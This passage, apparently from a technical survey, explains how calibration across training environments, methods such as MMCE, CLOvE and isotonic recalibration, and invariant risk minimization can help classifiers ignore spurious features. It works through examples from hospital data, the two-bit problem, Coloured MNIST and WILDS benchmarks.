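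*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) also proposes reversing the condition. Instead of fixing the average of Y given f(X), as IRM does, it requires the average of f(X) given Y to be the same in every environment, which is a weaker form of separation. Huh and Baidya object that IRM never compares environments directly. Each environment has to match a common function of the score, and the environments agree only as a consequence. IRMv1 replaces this function with an average that varies between environments, so matching it no longer makes the environments agree. This criticism of IRMv1 is sound, but it does not affect calibration, which keeps the comparison at every score.

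With labels of 1 and −1, the practical version of their condition requires the average of f(X)·Y to be the same in every environment, where f(X) is the linear score. In the Gaussian example, with weight v on the stable feature and w on the spurious one, this means

1.5v + 3w = 1.5v + 2w

so w = 0. Two environments are enough here, whereas calibration needed a third. In general, the condition removes d_sp spurious features if there are more than d_sp sufficiently varied environments, and the features need not be Gaussian. But the proof assumes that the distribution of the label and its relation to the stable features are the same everywhere, so it does not cover hospitals with different shares of smokers.

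The choice therefore depends on why the rates differ. Sufficiency is the better target if recorded causes explain the difference, and separation is better if the difference is unexplained and the useful inputs are effects of the illness. If the developer must use both causes and effects, and the rate also varies for unrecorded reasons, the right features satisfy neither condition.

### Models that fit their training data perfectly

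Even when these conditions agree, a model with far more parameters than training examples may not satisfy any of them. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald and colleagues study a model in which half of the patients are ill and the inputs in environment e are

x = y μ_c + y θₑ μ_s + noise

Here μ_c is the stable direction, μ_s is a spurious direction orthogonal to it, and θₑ is between −1 and 1. The noise is the same in all environments. With these assumptions, calibration and separation each force a linear classifier w to have w·μ_s = 0 when two environments have different values of θₑ, so there is no dispute here over which condition to require.

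The difficulty is finding such a classifier from limited data. With many more dimensions than patients, a learning algorithm has essentially no information about directions outside the span of its training examples. Its classifier is therefore, in effect, a weighted sum

w = Σᵢ βᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

With so many dimensions, the noise in different patients' records is nearly orthogonal, so a training patient's score depends mostly on that patient's own weight βᵢ. Classifying every patient correctly by some margin therefore requires positive weights. But each patient from a hospital with θ = 1 contributes μ_s along with μ_c, and positive weights cannot cancel the μ_s terms.

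Suppose there are 800 patients from hospital A, where θ = 1, and 100 from hospital B, where θ = 0, and let μ_s be twice as long as μ_c. With equal weights, w·μ_s is proportional to 800 × 4 = 3,200 and w·μ_c to 900 × 1 = 900. At a hospital where θ = −1, the spurious part outweighs the stable part by more than three to one, so the classifier is wrong more than half the time.

The classifier w = μ_c ignores the spurious direction and fits the data perfectly, but the theorem shows that no algorithm can reliably tell it apart from the many others that also fit. The margin can be arbitrarily small. The result is strongest when one hospital supplies most of the patients. With equal numbers of patients and a small margin, it requires θ near zero or above at the second hospital and a stable signal sufficiently weaker than the spurious one. The theorem therefore proves that perfect fitting can prevent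 invariance, but it does not establish how often this happens with real data.

The remedy that Wald and colleagues propose has two stages:

1. Split each hospital's data in half. On one half, train a separate classifier wₑ for each hospital, which may fit its data perfectly.
2. On the other half, choose two numbers v₁ and v₂ and use the combined classifier v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. Choose them to predict the label as well as possible, subject to ill patients having the same average score at both hospitals.

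Suppose θ is 1 at A and 0.5 at B. With enough data, the useful parts of the two classifiers are μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s. Weighting them by v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1 cancels the spurious direction and leaves 0.5μ_c. The method works because the second stage fits only two numbers, so it has little room to overfit. It requires the two values of θ to differ noticeably.

In simulations with 800 and 100 patients, IRMv1 and four other invariance methods improved on ERM when there were few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, all five fitted the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, while the two-stage method kept its accuracy. Wald and colleagues did not include CLOvE, but its penalty should have the same problem when computed on perfectly fitted training data.

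They also used photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds, and penalized differences between backgrounds in the rate of missed waterbirds. When they trained a single classifier, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap between those rates by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. This version reused the training data in the second stage, so the improvement came from fitting only two numbers, not from held-out data.

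Recalibrating a single score on held-out patients is a weaker remedy than the two-stage method. It can correct the stated probabilities, but it cannot remove a mark's contribution, because patients with the same original score also get the same recalibrated score. The two-stage method has a separate score from each hospital, so it can remove the contribution by subtracting one score from the other.

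## Training and post-processing methods that target calibration in each environment

A developer can add a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss, which changes how the network uses its features. A developer can also adjust the scores of a trained network, which takes less compute. Wald and colleagues proposed methods of both kinds.

### Why ECE makes a poor training loss

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. This works well only if the loss varies smoothly with the predictions. ECE doesn't, because the averages of two bins jump when a prediction crosses the edge between them.

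Suppose a network makes one correct prediction with confidence 0.81 and one wrong prediction with confidence 0.79. With ten bins, the two fall into different bins, and ECE is (0.19 + 0.79)/2 = 0.49. If the second confidence rises to 0.80, they share a bin with an average confidence of 0.805 and an accuracy of one half. ECE then drops by more than a third, to 0.305, even though the wrong prediction became more confident.

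Researchers have trained on versions of ECE that soften these jumps. In *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024), an ECE loss with fixed bins destabilized the training of an ensemble, a group of networks that predict jointly. Drawing the bin edges at random and averaging over many draws made training stable. *Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization* (2023) instead gives every prediction its own bin and weights its neighbours by a smooth function of distance.

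### MMCE

Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, avoid bins altogether. Let rᵢ be the network's confidence in the class it picked for case i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the pick was correct and 0 if it was wrong. For m predictions, the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) is the square root of

MMCE² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ)

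The kernel k equals 1 when two confidences are equal and shrinks as they move apart. Two errors with the same sign raise the total and two with opposite signs lower it, with a larger effect when the confidences are closer. Kumar and colleagues used the Laplacian kernel exp(−|r − r′|/0.4). Wald and colleagues used a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ(r − r′)²), with γ = 2.5.

Here is the calculation for three predictions with the RBF kernel:

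| Prediction | Confidence r | Correct | Error c − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | No | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.4 |

Each prediction paired with itself contributes its squared error, and these add up to 0.01 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.81. The other pairs contribute:

- 1 and 2: 0.1 × (−0.8) × 0.9753 = −0.0780
- 1 and 3: 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7985 = 0.0319
- 2 and 3: −0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9048 = −0.2895

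Each of these counts twice, so the total is 0.81 − 0.6712 = 0.1388. Dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives an MMCE of 0.124. If the kernel were 1 for every pair, the result would be the size of the average error, 0.1. A kernel this broad therefore mostly measures whether the network is overconfident or underconfident overall.

*h-calibration* (2025) equivalently describes MMCE as the largest average weighted error, where each error is weighted by a function of the confidence chosen from a class of smooth functions. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a universal kernel, this maximum is zero exactly when the confidences are calibrated. A kernel is universal if its functions can approximate any continuous function of the confidence. Both kernels above are universal.

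According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), MMCE is a consistent calibration measure with the Laplacian kernel but not with the Gaussian (RBF) kernel. Roughly, consistency means that a small value guarantees that the predictor is close to a calibrated one. For example, if half of the predictions have confidence 0.6 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.7 and are right 60% of the time, then ECE is 0.1. MMCE is 0.033 with the Laplacian kernel but only 0.011 with the Gaussian kernel, under which the opposite errors at these neighbouring confidences almost cancel.

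### MMCE on a single distribution

Kumar and colleagues added MMCE to the ordinary loss for 11 combinations of dataset and network, and ECE fell in all of them. It dropped from 4.3% to 1.2% for one network on small colour photographs, and from 16.5% to 6.5% on newsgroup posts. Changes in accuracy ranged from −0.5 to +2.6 percentage points.

These figures come from a reweighted version of MMCE, which gives the correct and the incorrect predictions in a batch equal total weight. It is used because networks make fewer mistakes on training data than on new data. For the network on colour photographs, the unweighted version reduced ECE only to 3.2%. But the theorem does not cover the reweighted version. If a network has confidence 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, the correct predictions have an error of 0.1 and the incorrect ones an error of −0.9. When the two groups have equal total weight,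 these errors no longer cancel, so the penalty pushes a calibrated network towards underconfidence. That can help on training data, where accuracy is higher than on new data, but it makes the method's practical success weak evidence for the theory.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, divides the network's raw outputs by one number fitted on held-out data. It gave a lower ECE than MMCE training in seven of the ten cases where Kumar and colleagues tried it, but it also lowered many justified confidences. For another network on the same photographs, 40% of predictions had a confidence above 0.99 after temperature scaling, compared with 72% after MMCE training. More than 99% of these high-confidence predictions were correct with either method.

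The test data in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training data. A developer who only wants calibrated scores on such data has little need for a penalty. The case for a penalty in OOD generalization is that, unlike temperature scaling, it can change which features the network uses.

### CLOvE

Wald and colleagues turn MMCE into a training method called calibration loss over environments (CLOvE). Each step of training works as follows:

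1. Draw a separate batch of cases from each training environment.
2. Compute the ordinary loss, such as cross-entropy, on every batch.
3. Compute MMCE within each batch, pairing cases only with others from the same environment.
4. Change the network's weights to reduce the sum

Σₑ lossᵉ + λ Σₑ MMCEᵉ

The number λ sets how much calibration counts against the ordinary loss, and the developer has to tune it.

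MMCE must be computed on a separate batch from each environment because calibration errors can cancel when the data are pooled. The classifier whose score of 0.9 corresponded to a frequency of 0.85 at hospital A and 0.95 at hospital B has an MMCE of zero on the pooled patients. When all confidences are equal, MMCE is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is 0.05 at each hospital and the total penalty is 0.10λ.

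The amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size, since a batch of 128 has 16,384 pairs and a batch of 256 has four times as many. In practice the increase is small. Kumar and colleagues found that batches of about 100 were enough and that the running time rose by no more than 10%.

Such batches give a noisy estimate, however. If a perfectly calibrated network has confidence 0.9 on each of 100 cases, its accuracy on them typically differs from 0.9 by about 0.03, and MMCE on the batch is about 0.03 instead of zero. A real gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy is not much larger than this noise. Averaging over many training steps helps. The error bound that Kumar and colleagues prove is too loose to be useful here, since for 100 cases it guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.65 of the true value with 95% probability.

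Wald and colleagues also use CLOvE to fine-tune the top layers of a pretrained network, which combine features that the lower layers compute. Fine-tuning takes little compute and can reduce the weight on a technician's mark, but only if the lower layers represent the mark separately enough from signs of disease. In experiments on a single distribution, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning with MMCE improved calibration less than training from scratch.

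Perfectly fitted training data is a problem for MMCE because every cᵢ is then 1, so MMCE only pushes confidences towards 1. Kumar and colleagues point out that the ordinary loss already does this.

### What a zero penalty guarantees

Kumar and colleagues conclude from their theorem that MMCE is a proper scoring rule. In the usual sense, a scoring rule scores each prediction against its outcome, and it is proper if giving the true probability achieves the best expected score. It is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are strictly proper. MMCE is instead computed over pairs of predictions and their outcomes, and many uninformative forecasts minimize it. For example, if half of the patients at each hospital are ill, a network that outputs 0.5 for everyone has zero MMCE at every hospital.

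CLOvE is therefore not a proper scoring rule in the usual sense either. It relies on the ordinary loss to make the network distinguish between patients. The clinical study that trained on ECE added cross-entropy for the same reason, to keep the network from simply predicting how common each class is. A zero penalty also doesn't rule out spurious features. In the Gaussian example, the classifier with s = 2x_ns + x_sp has zero penalty in both training environments and a lower ordinary loss than the classifier based on the stable feature alone, so no value of λ would make CLOvE select the stable classifier.

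Even when the penalty favours the right answer, training may not reach it. Take again the example where half of the patients are ill and the technician's mark, the only input, matches in 90% of cases at hospital A and 80% at B. The safest prediction for a new hospital is 0.5 for everyone, but ERM has a confidence of 0.85 in every case. Lowering that confidence step by step changes the penalty like this:

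| Confidence | MMCE at A | MMCE at B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 for everyone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With cross-entropy as the ordinary loss and λ above about 5.4, a constant prediction of 0.5 has a lower total loss than the ERM solution. But the total loss rises on the way from the ERM solution to the constant, and drops only at the end, when the network stops predicting different classes for marked and unmarked patients. Gradient descent that starts from the ERM solution will therefore stay near it, however large λ is. A stable feature as a second input may provide an easier route, so the example shows only that a large λ doesn't guarantee that training will leave the ERM solution.

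A further gap in the guarantee comes from measuring confidence in the picked class (the "top label") instead of the probability of illness. Suppose that half of the patients at each hospital score 0.9 and half score 0.1:

| Score | Frequency of illness at A | Frequency of illness at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The network scores every patient either 0.9 or 0.1, and its confidence is 0.9 in both cases, because a score of 0.1 means 90% confidence that the patient is healthy. At hospital A it is right for about 95% of the patients scored 0.9 and 85% of those scored 0.1, or 90% overall. At hospital B the two figures are reversed, and it is again right for 90% overall. MMCE is therefore zero at both hospitals, although every score is off by 0.05 and corresponds to a different rate of illness at each. The classifier is neither calibrated nor invariant by the definitions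 of Wald and colleagues.

The top-label penalty can therefore miss unexplained differences in the rate of illness, which move both frequencies in the same direction, but it detects a change in how reliable a mark is.

For two classes, the problem is easily fixed by using the definition of MMCE in *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022), which replaces c − r with Y − f(X), where f(X) is the probability of the positive class. With the RBF kernel, this version gives 0.039 at each hospital in the table. For more than two classes, *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) provides a kernel measure that compares all the class probabilities with the outcomes, and shows that MMCE is the special case that uses only the top label.

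### Naive and robust isotonic regression

The post-processing methods of Wald and colleagues leave the network unchanged and apply a function z to its scores. They fit z by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on held-out data. The pool adjacent violators algorithm does this by sorting the cases by score and merging neighbours whenever the frequency of illness would otherwise fall as the score rises. For five patients with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, it merges the second and third, and the new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

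Naive calibration fits one isotonic regression to the pooled held-out data from all training environments. If the classifier is invariant and its errors do not change the order of the scores, this recovers the relabelling g of Lemma 1, given enough data. It ignores environment labels, however, so it cannot notice errors that cancel between hospitals. Robust calibration uses the labels to minimize the squared error in the worst environment:

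minimize over non-decreasing z: maxₑ (1/Nₑ) Σ_{i in e} (z(f(xᵢ)) − yᵢ)²

where Nₑ is the number of held-out cases from environment e.

The squared error includes the randomness of the outcomes, so the environment with the highest error may not be the worst calibrated one. Suppose again that 85% of patients are ill at hospital A and 95% at B, and that every patient scores 0.9. With equal numbers of patients at each hospital, naive calibration leaves the score unchanged. Robust calibration changes it to 0.85, because any other score would increase the squared error at A, where the error is highest. The error at A is then 0.1275, all of it from the randomness of the outcomes, and the error at B is 0.0575. The score is now perfectly calibrated at A, but the gap at B has doubled to 0.10. Robust calibration limits the error in the hardest environment, which is a sensible aim but different from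 calibration in each one.

Neither version can do much for accuracy with two classes. Because z never decreases, the patients with z(f(x)) above one half are exactly those whose original score lies above some threshold t. Classifying them as ill gives the same accuracy as the original classifier with t in place of one half. (With three or more classes, a separate function for each class can change which one comes out on top.)

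A better threshold can still help. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, one network flagged almost no edema cases at a new hospital, even though it still ranked patients well. But in environment 3 of the Gaussian example, ill and healthy patients have average scores of 1 and −1 with the same spread, so the threshold is already optimal and no monotone relabelling can raise the accuracy above 67.3%.

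Liu (2022), in *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE and Naive Calibration*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested naive calibration on 200 synthetic datasets. Each had four training and four test environments, with four stable and four spurious features. The changes in average accuracy in the test environments were:

| Classifier | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
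|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.032 | 0.024 to 0.041 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.021 | 0.014 to 0.031 |
| Neural network | 0.015 | 0.011 to 0.019 |
| Random forest | 0.010 | −0.004 to 0.023 |
| Decision tree | 0.009 | −0.001 to 0.021 |
| AdaBoost | 0.005 | 0.003 to 0.010 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.001 | −0.004 to 0.005 |

Four of the seven gains are statistically significant, but all are small. Liu also reports significant gains in AUC for the same four classifiers, which is surprising because AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks patients, and isotonic regression can change that ranking only by creating ties. The software routine Liu used can also train several copies of the classifier and average their predictions in its default setting. Ties, averaging and better thresholds could together account for the gains without any classifier relying less on the spurious features.

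### Later methods

Later researchers have mostly reused CLOvE or changed one of its parts. *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning* (2023) applies it to networks that must handle classes absent from the training data. The paper treats CLOvE as one of three interchangeable penalties, alongside IRM and a penalty on the variance of the loss across environments. The variance penalty penalizes differences in loss between environments, but calibration does not require equal losses. For example, a classifier can be calibrated at every hospital and still have a higher loss at one where patients are harder to diagnose.

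Marx, Zalouk and Ermon (2023), in *Calibration by Distribution Matching*, extend the kernel approach to regression, where a prediction is not simply right or wrong. They treat calibration as a match between the distribution the model forecasts and the distribution of actual outcomes, and train on the difference between them alongside a proper scoring rule. Their measure is defined for a single data distribution, but a developer could compute it in each environment and add up the results, as CLOvE does with MMCE.

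*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) addresses covariate shift by penalizing differences between domains in expected probabilities, rather than miscalibration within each domain. In its image experiments, a penalty on calibration error within a domain often did no better under shift than leaving the network uncalibrated. This gives reason for caution about within-domain penalties in general, although the experiments didn't test the sum over several environments that defines CLOvE. To tune the penalty weight, the paper suggests starting from the total cross-entropy divided by the total penalty, which makes the two terms equally large.

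*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) uses calibration only to evaluate its new penalties, which are variants of IRMv1 and do not penalize miscalibration itself.

Post-processing has moved away from applying a single recalibration to all environments. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) fits a temperature for each training domain and learns to predict the temperature from the input, so that it can choose one for a new domain. In tests on corrupted photographs, microscope images of cells and pictures of landmarks, with ECE measured separately in each domain, the method had lower errors than ordinary temperature scaling in both training and new domains.

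This flexibility is a disadvantage for detecting spurious features. The method can correct a score of 0.9 towards 0.85 on films that look like hospital A's and towards 0.95 on films that look like hospital B's. Calibration would then improve at both hospitals because the input reveals the hospital, as the scanner's stamp did earlier, but the network would still use the mark in the same way. Dividing by a positive temperature also never changes which class the network picks, so the method leaves accuracy in new environments unchanged.

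## Constructed tests: two binary features and coloured digits

Researchers cannot be certain which features are stable in real data, so they also test invariance methods on artificial problems, where they decide how each feature relates to the label. In the simplest of these, calibration in two environments rules out the spurious feature, but IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, sometimes does not.

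### The two-bit problem

Kamath and colleagues use a label Y that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two inputs that are also 1 or −1. The stable bit X₁ disagrees with the label in a fraction α of cases in every environment. The spurious bit X₂ disagrees in a fraction β that varies between environments. Given the label, the two bits are independent. When both are positive, the chance of a positive label is

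(1 − α)(1 − β) / [(1 − α)(1 − β) + αβ]

With α = 0.25, the chances are:

| β | Both bits positive | Only the stable bit positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (training) | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 (training) | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 (test) | 0.25 | 0.96 |

This test adds a stable feature to the earlier example of the technician's mark. When the two features indicate different labels, ERM predicts from the spurious one, so its accuracy is 85% on the training environments and 10% on the test environment. A classifier that uses only the stable feature is 75% accurate in every environment.

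### Only two predictors are calibrated in both environments

Flipping the label and both bits together leaves the distribution unchanged. We can therefore start with odd predictors, for which flipping both bits changes a score p into 1 − p. Two scores describe such a predictor, one for when both bits are positive and one for when only the stable bit is positive.

An input with its own score must have a score equal to its frequency of positive labels. Inputs that share a score must have one equal to their joint frequency. This leaves six calibrated odd predictors in each environment:

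| What the score depends on | Two scores at β = 0.1 | Two scores at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 0.96, 0.25 | 0.92, 0.43 |
| Both bits, but 0.5 when they disagree | 0.96, 0.50 | 0.92, 0.50 |
| Both bits, but 0.5 when they agree | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.43 |
| Spurious bit | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Stable bit | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Nothing | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Only the last two rows are the same in both environments. The stable bit has a squared error of 0.1875 and the constant has 0.25, so adding the ordinary loss selects the stable bit. Kamath and colleagues prove that the same two predictors remain for any α and any two values of β, even when the predictor isn't required to be odd.

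CLOvE uses top-label confidence, which does no harm when the predictor is odd, because the scores p and 1 − p are then miscalibrated by the same amount.

### Why IRMv1 has extra solutions

IRMv1 replaces IRM's constraint with a penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalizing the distance between the current classifier w and the best one for each environment, but this penalty jumps at exactly the invariant solution. They then observed that any rescaling of w can be absorbed into the representation, so they fixed w at 1 and penalized the slope of the loss there:

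minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ (d/dw Rᵉ(w·f) at w = 1)² ] over f

Let f(X) now be the predicted average of Y, between −1 and 1, so that the probability of a positive label is (1 + f)/2. Under squared loss, the penalty is zero when

E[(f(X) − Y) f(X)] = 0

This is one equation per environment, so an error at one score can cancel an error at another. Calibration instead requires the average of f(X) − Y to be zero at every score. Kamath and colleagues show that a representation with several dimensions and a linear w would accept exactly the same predictors.

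Every odd predictor has the form f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, so it is a point in a plane. With a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, the equation becomes

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂

The zeros of the IRMv1 penalty form an ellipse that passes through the six calibrated predictors. Wald and colleagues point out that IRMv1 is zero along a curve, while MMCE is zero only at isolated points. Curves from different environments can cross at points that are not calibrated predictors.

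To find the crossings, subtract the equations for two environments, which gives 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂. If w₂ = 0, the solutions are the constant and the stable bit. Otherwise

w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²))

These two extra solutions use the spurious bit and exist only if a² is greater than 1/2, which means α is below 0.146 or above 0.854. At α = 0.25 neither exists, and IRMv1 has the right optimum. Léon Bottou, a co-inventor of IRM, supplied this derivation to Kamath and colleagues.

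### A case where IRMv1 does worse than ERM

Kamath and colleagues' main counterexample has α = 0.1 and training environments with β = 0.2 and 0.25. The following table converts their predictors to probabilities and gives the squared error of each:

| Predictor | Score, both bits positive | Score, only stable bit positive | Error at β = 0.2 | Error at β = 0.25 | Error at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
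| ERM | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.152 |
| Stable bit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| IRMv1 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.084 | 0.191 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

(For ERM at β = 0.9, their paper gives a loss equivalent to 0.14, but the predictor they print has an error of 0.152.)

At β = 0.2, the IRMv1 predictor's score of 0.978 is too high by 0.005 and its score of 0.647 is too low by 0.045. The smaller error gets more weight because the bits agree in 74% of cases and the prediction is further from one half when they do. The weighted errors cancel exactly, but a calibration plot would show both errors.

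Adding environments doesn't remove the extra solution, because its penalty is zero for every β. IRMv1 selects it whenever the average β in training is below about 0.29. A larger λ moves the predictor from the ERM solution towards one that relies more on the spurious bit.

The counterexample matters less if the developer only needs a yes-or-no answer. ERM, IRMv1 and a predictor that uses only the stable bit all give the same answers here, and 90% of them are correct in every environment, so the failure affects only the probabilities.

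Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that no choice of λ can make IRMv1 use the stable bit in such cases, because the extra solution also has zero penalty and has a lower training loss. They add a penalty on the variance of the loss across environments. This restores the correct answer because the extra solution's loss varies with β and the stable bit's does not.

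One weakness of calibration in constructed problems is its sensitivity to sampling noise. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with α = 0.25 and changed the rates slightly, as a finite sample would, so that α was 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. Only the constant predictor then met IRMv1's condition exactly. The same is true of exact calibration, because the stable bit would need a slightly different score in each environment. A moderately weighted penalty can tolerate such differences.

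In another example from the paper, two predictors are calibrated in every environment but only one is a safe choice. Each predictor uses a different input. Both inputs take the values −1, 0 or 1, and each on its own has the same relation to the label in every environment. One input is like a medical test that returns an inconclusive 0 more often in some environments than in others. If the test is rarely inconclusive in the training environments, the predictor based on it has the lower training loss, so both IRM and calibration with the ordinary loss select it. In an environment where nearly every result is 0, that predictor is still calibrated but no better than a constant.

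### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues made an image version of the problem from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but some labels are flipped at random, so the digit disagrees with the label at a rate of α = 0.25. Each image is red or green, and the colour disagrees with the label at a rate of β = 0.1 or 0.2 in training and 0.9 in the test.

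The design avoids both of the main difficulties described earlier. Half of the labels are positive in every environment, so there are no unexplained differences in rates. The input also gives almost no information about the environment. If the two training environments are the same size, an image whose digit and colour agree has a 52% chance of coming from the one with β = 0.1, and an image whose digit and colour disagree has a 46% chance. A network therefore cannot become calibrated in both environments by recognizing which one an image came from.

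In Coloured MNIST, the stable feature is known and two environments are enough to identify it, so the benchmark tests whether training can find a solution that is known to exist. If CLOvE fails, the cause is the penalty or the optimization, not a lack of suitable environments. Success on Coloured MNIST is not evidence that hospitals differ in the ways the theory requires.

Results also depend on which environments the test includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did much worse in the environment with reversed colours than in the others. Adding another environment with the usual colours did not change this, but adding a second reversed one brought the worst accuracy much closer to the median.

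### The runs by Wald and colleagues

Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks with each of ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE, using randomly drawn settings. To reproduce the failure of IRMv1, they trained on environments (0.1, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.05) and tested on (0.9, 0.05), where the first number is the rate at which the digit disagrees with the label and the second is the rate at which the colour does. The colour rate is the same in all three environments, so colour is the stable feature and the digit is spurious.

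In the two-bit version of this problem, the cross-entropy loss on the test environment is 0.20 for a predictor that uses only the stable feature, 0.44 for ERM and 0.52 for the IRMv1 optimum. Most CLOvE networks came close to the optimal invariant loss, while the losses of the IRMv1 networks were more scattered. The CLOvE network with the lowest training objective was very close to the invariant optimum, and the corresponding IRMv1 network was close to the poor IRMv1 optimum. Comparing these two networks is more useful than comparing all of them, because a developer can compute the training objective without test data.

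The result supports the theory, but it is a favourable case. As in the counterexample above, the ideal solutions give different probabilities but the same yes-or-no answers. CLOvE was also trained for 5,001 steps on small batches, while the other methods were trained for 500 steps on the full data.

CLOvE had more trouble when the digit was the stable feature. Wald and colleagues attribute this to the networks misreading digits nearly as often as the label disagreed with the digit, which was 5% of the time. If a network misreads 3% of digits, its stable signal is wrong in 7.7% of cases instead of 5%. With cross-entropy, IRMv1's extra solutions disappear at about that error rate, so this version is also a poor test of the difference between the methods. In similar runs with cross-entropy, Kamath and colleagues found IRMv1's failure generally hard to see, though easier when colour was the stable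 feature.

In the original setting of Arjovsky and colleagues, with α = 0.25, IRMv1 and CLOvE both found networks close to the invariant optimum, but IRMv1 found more of them. Wald and colleagues suggest this was because they had not tuned CLOvE's range of settings.

### Independent runs

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, ran CLOvE on the original task from several starting points. One was a network they had pretrained to represent a wide range of features, which they either trained further or froze except for its top layer. Accuracy with reversed colours was:

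| Starting point | CLOvE | IRMv1 | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43.9 ± 4.2% | 54.0 ± 2.4% | 27.3 ± 0.4% |
| ERM training | 63.7 ± 2.5% | 68.9 ± 1.1% | 27.3 ± 0.4% |
| Wide range of features | 67.1 ± 3.8% | 66.5 ± 1.5% | 43.4 ± 2.8% |
| Wide range of features, frozen | 68.4 ± 0.8% | 69.9 ± 0.6% | 35.6 ± 1.2% |

A network trained on images without colour reached 72.1%. CLOvE came within four points of this ceiling, but when trained from random weights it did worse than guessing. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* reports similar figures for IRMv1, about 65%, and at best 68.1% for its own variants.

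Zhang and colleagues also ran six methods, including CLOvE, starting from a network that used only the digit and applying the largest penalty in their range. During training, the networks shifted back towards using colour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that spurious solutions or weak penalties could explain this. With α = 0.25, however, the best predictor that satisfies IRMv1's condition uses only the stable feature, as does the best exactly calibrated predictor. For IRMv1 and CLOvE, the shift therefore more likely happened because the penalty was too weak or too noisy.

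They then changed the noise levels so that the digit predicted the label better than colour did. CLOvE reached 71.9%, about the same as ERM (71.7%), while IRMv1 reached 80.3% and the best method 84.0%. This is the least favourable result for CLOvE, because its penalty brought no benefit even with the wide range of features available and frozen.

Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty weight, and the amount of ERM pretraining where they used it, using accuracy on the test environment. Developers cannot do this, and how the settings are chosen matters a great deal. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ERM, IRM and seven other methods, not including CLOvE, and chose the settings using held-out data from the training environments. With reversed colours, all nine methods were between 10.0% and 10.5% accurate, which is what a network gets by following colour alone.

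## Results on hospital, satellite, text and molecular data

With real data, nobody knows for certain which features are stable, so researchers hold out some environments and compare accuracy there. This comparison can show that a method helped but not why. Wald and colleagues ran the main trial of multi-domain calibration on real data, using four datasets from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways.

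### The WILDS trials

| Dataset | Task | Environments | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in an image of lymph node tissue | Hospitals | A fifth hospital |
| FMoW | Recognize one of 62 types of building or land use from a satellite image | Years and world regions | Later years |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | Eight identities that a comment may mention, such as Muslim or female | New comments about the same identities |
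| PovertyMap | Predict wealth from a satellite image | Countries, divided into urban and rural areas | Five new countries |

Only Camelyon17 and PovertyMap test a model in new places. The FMoW test covers new years in the same five regions, and the CivilComments test has no new environments. The environments in CivilComments also overlap, like the groups in multicalibration, because a comment can mention several identities.

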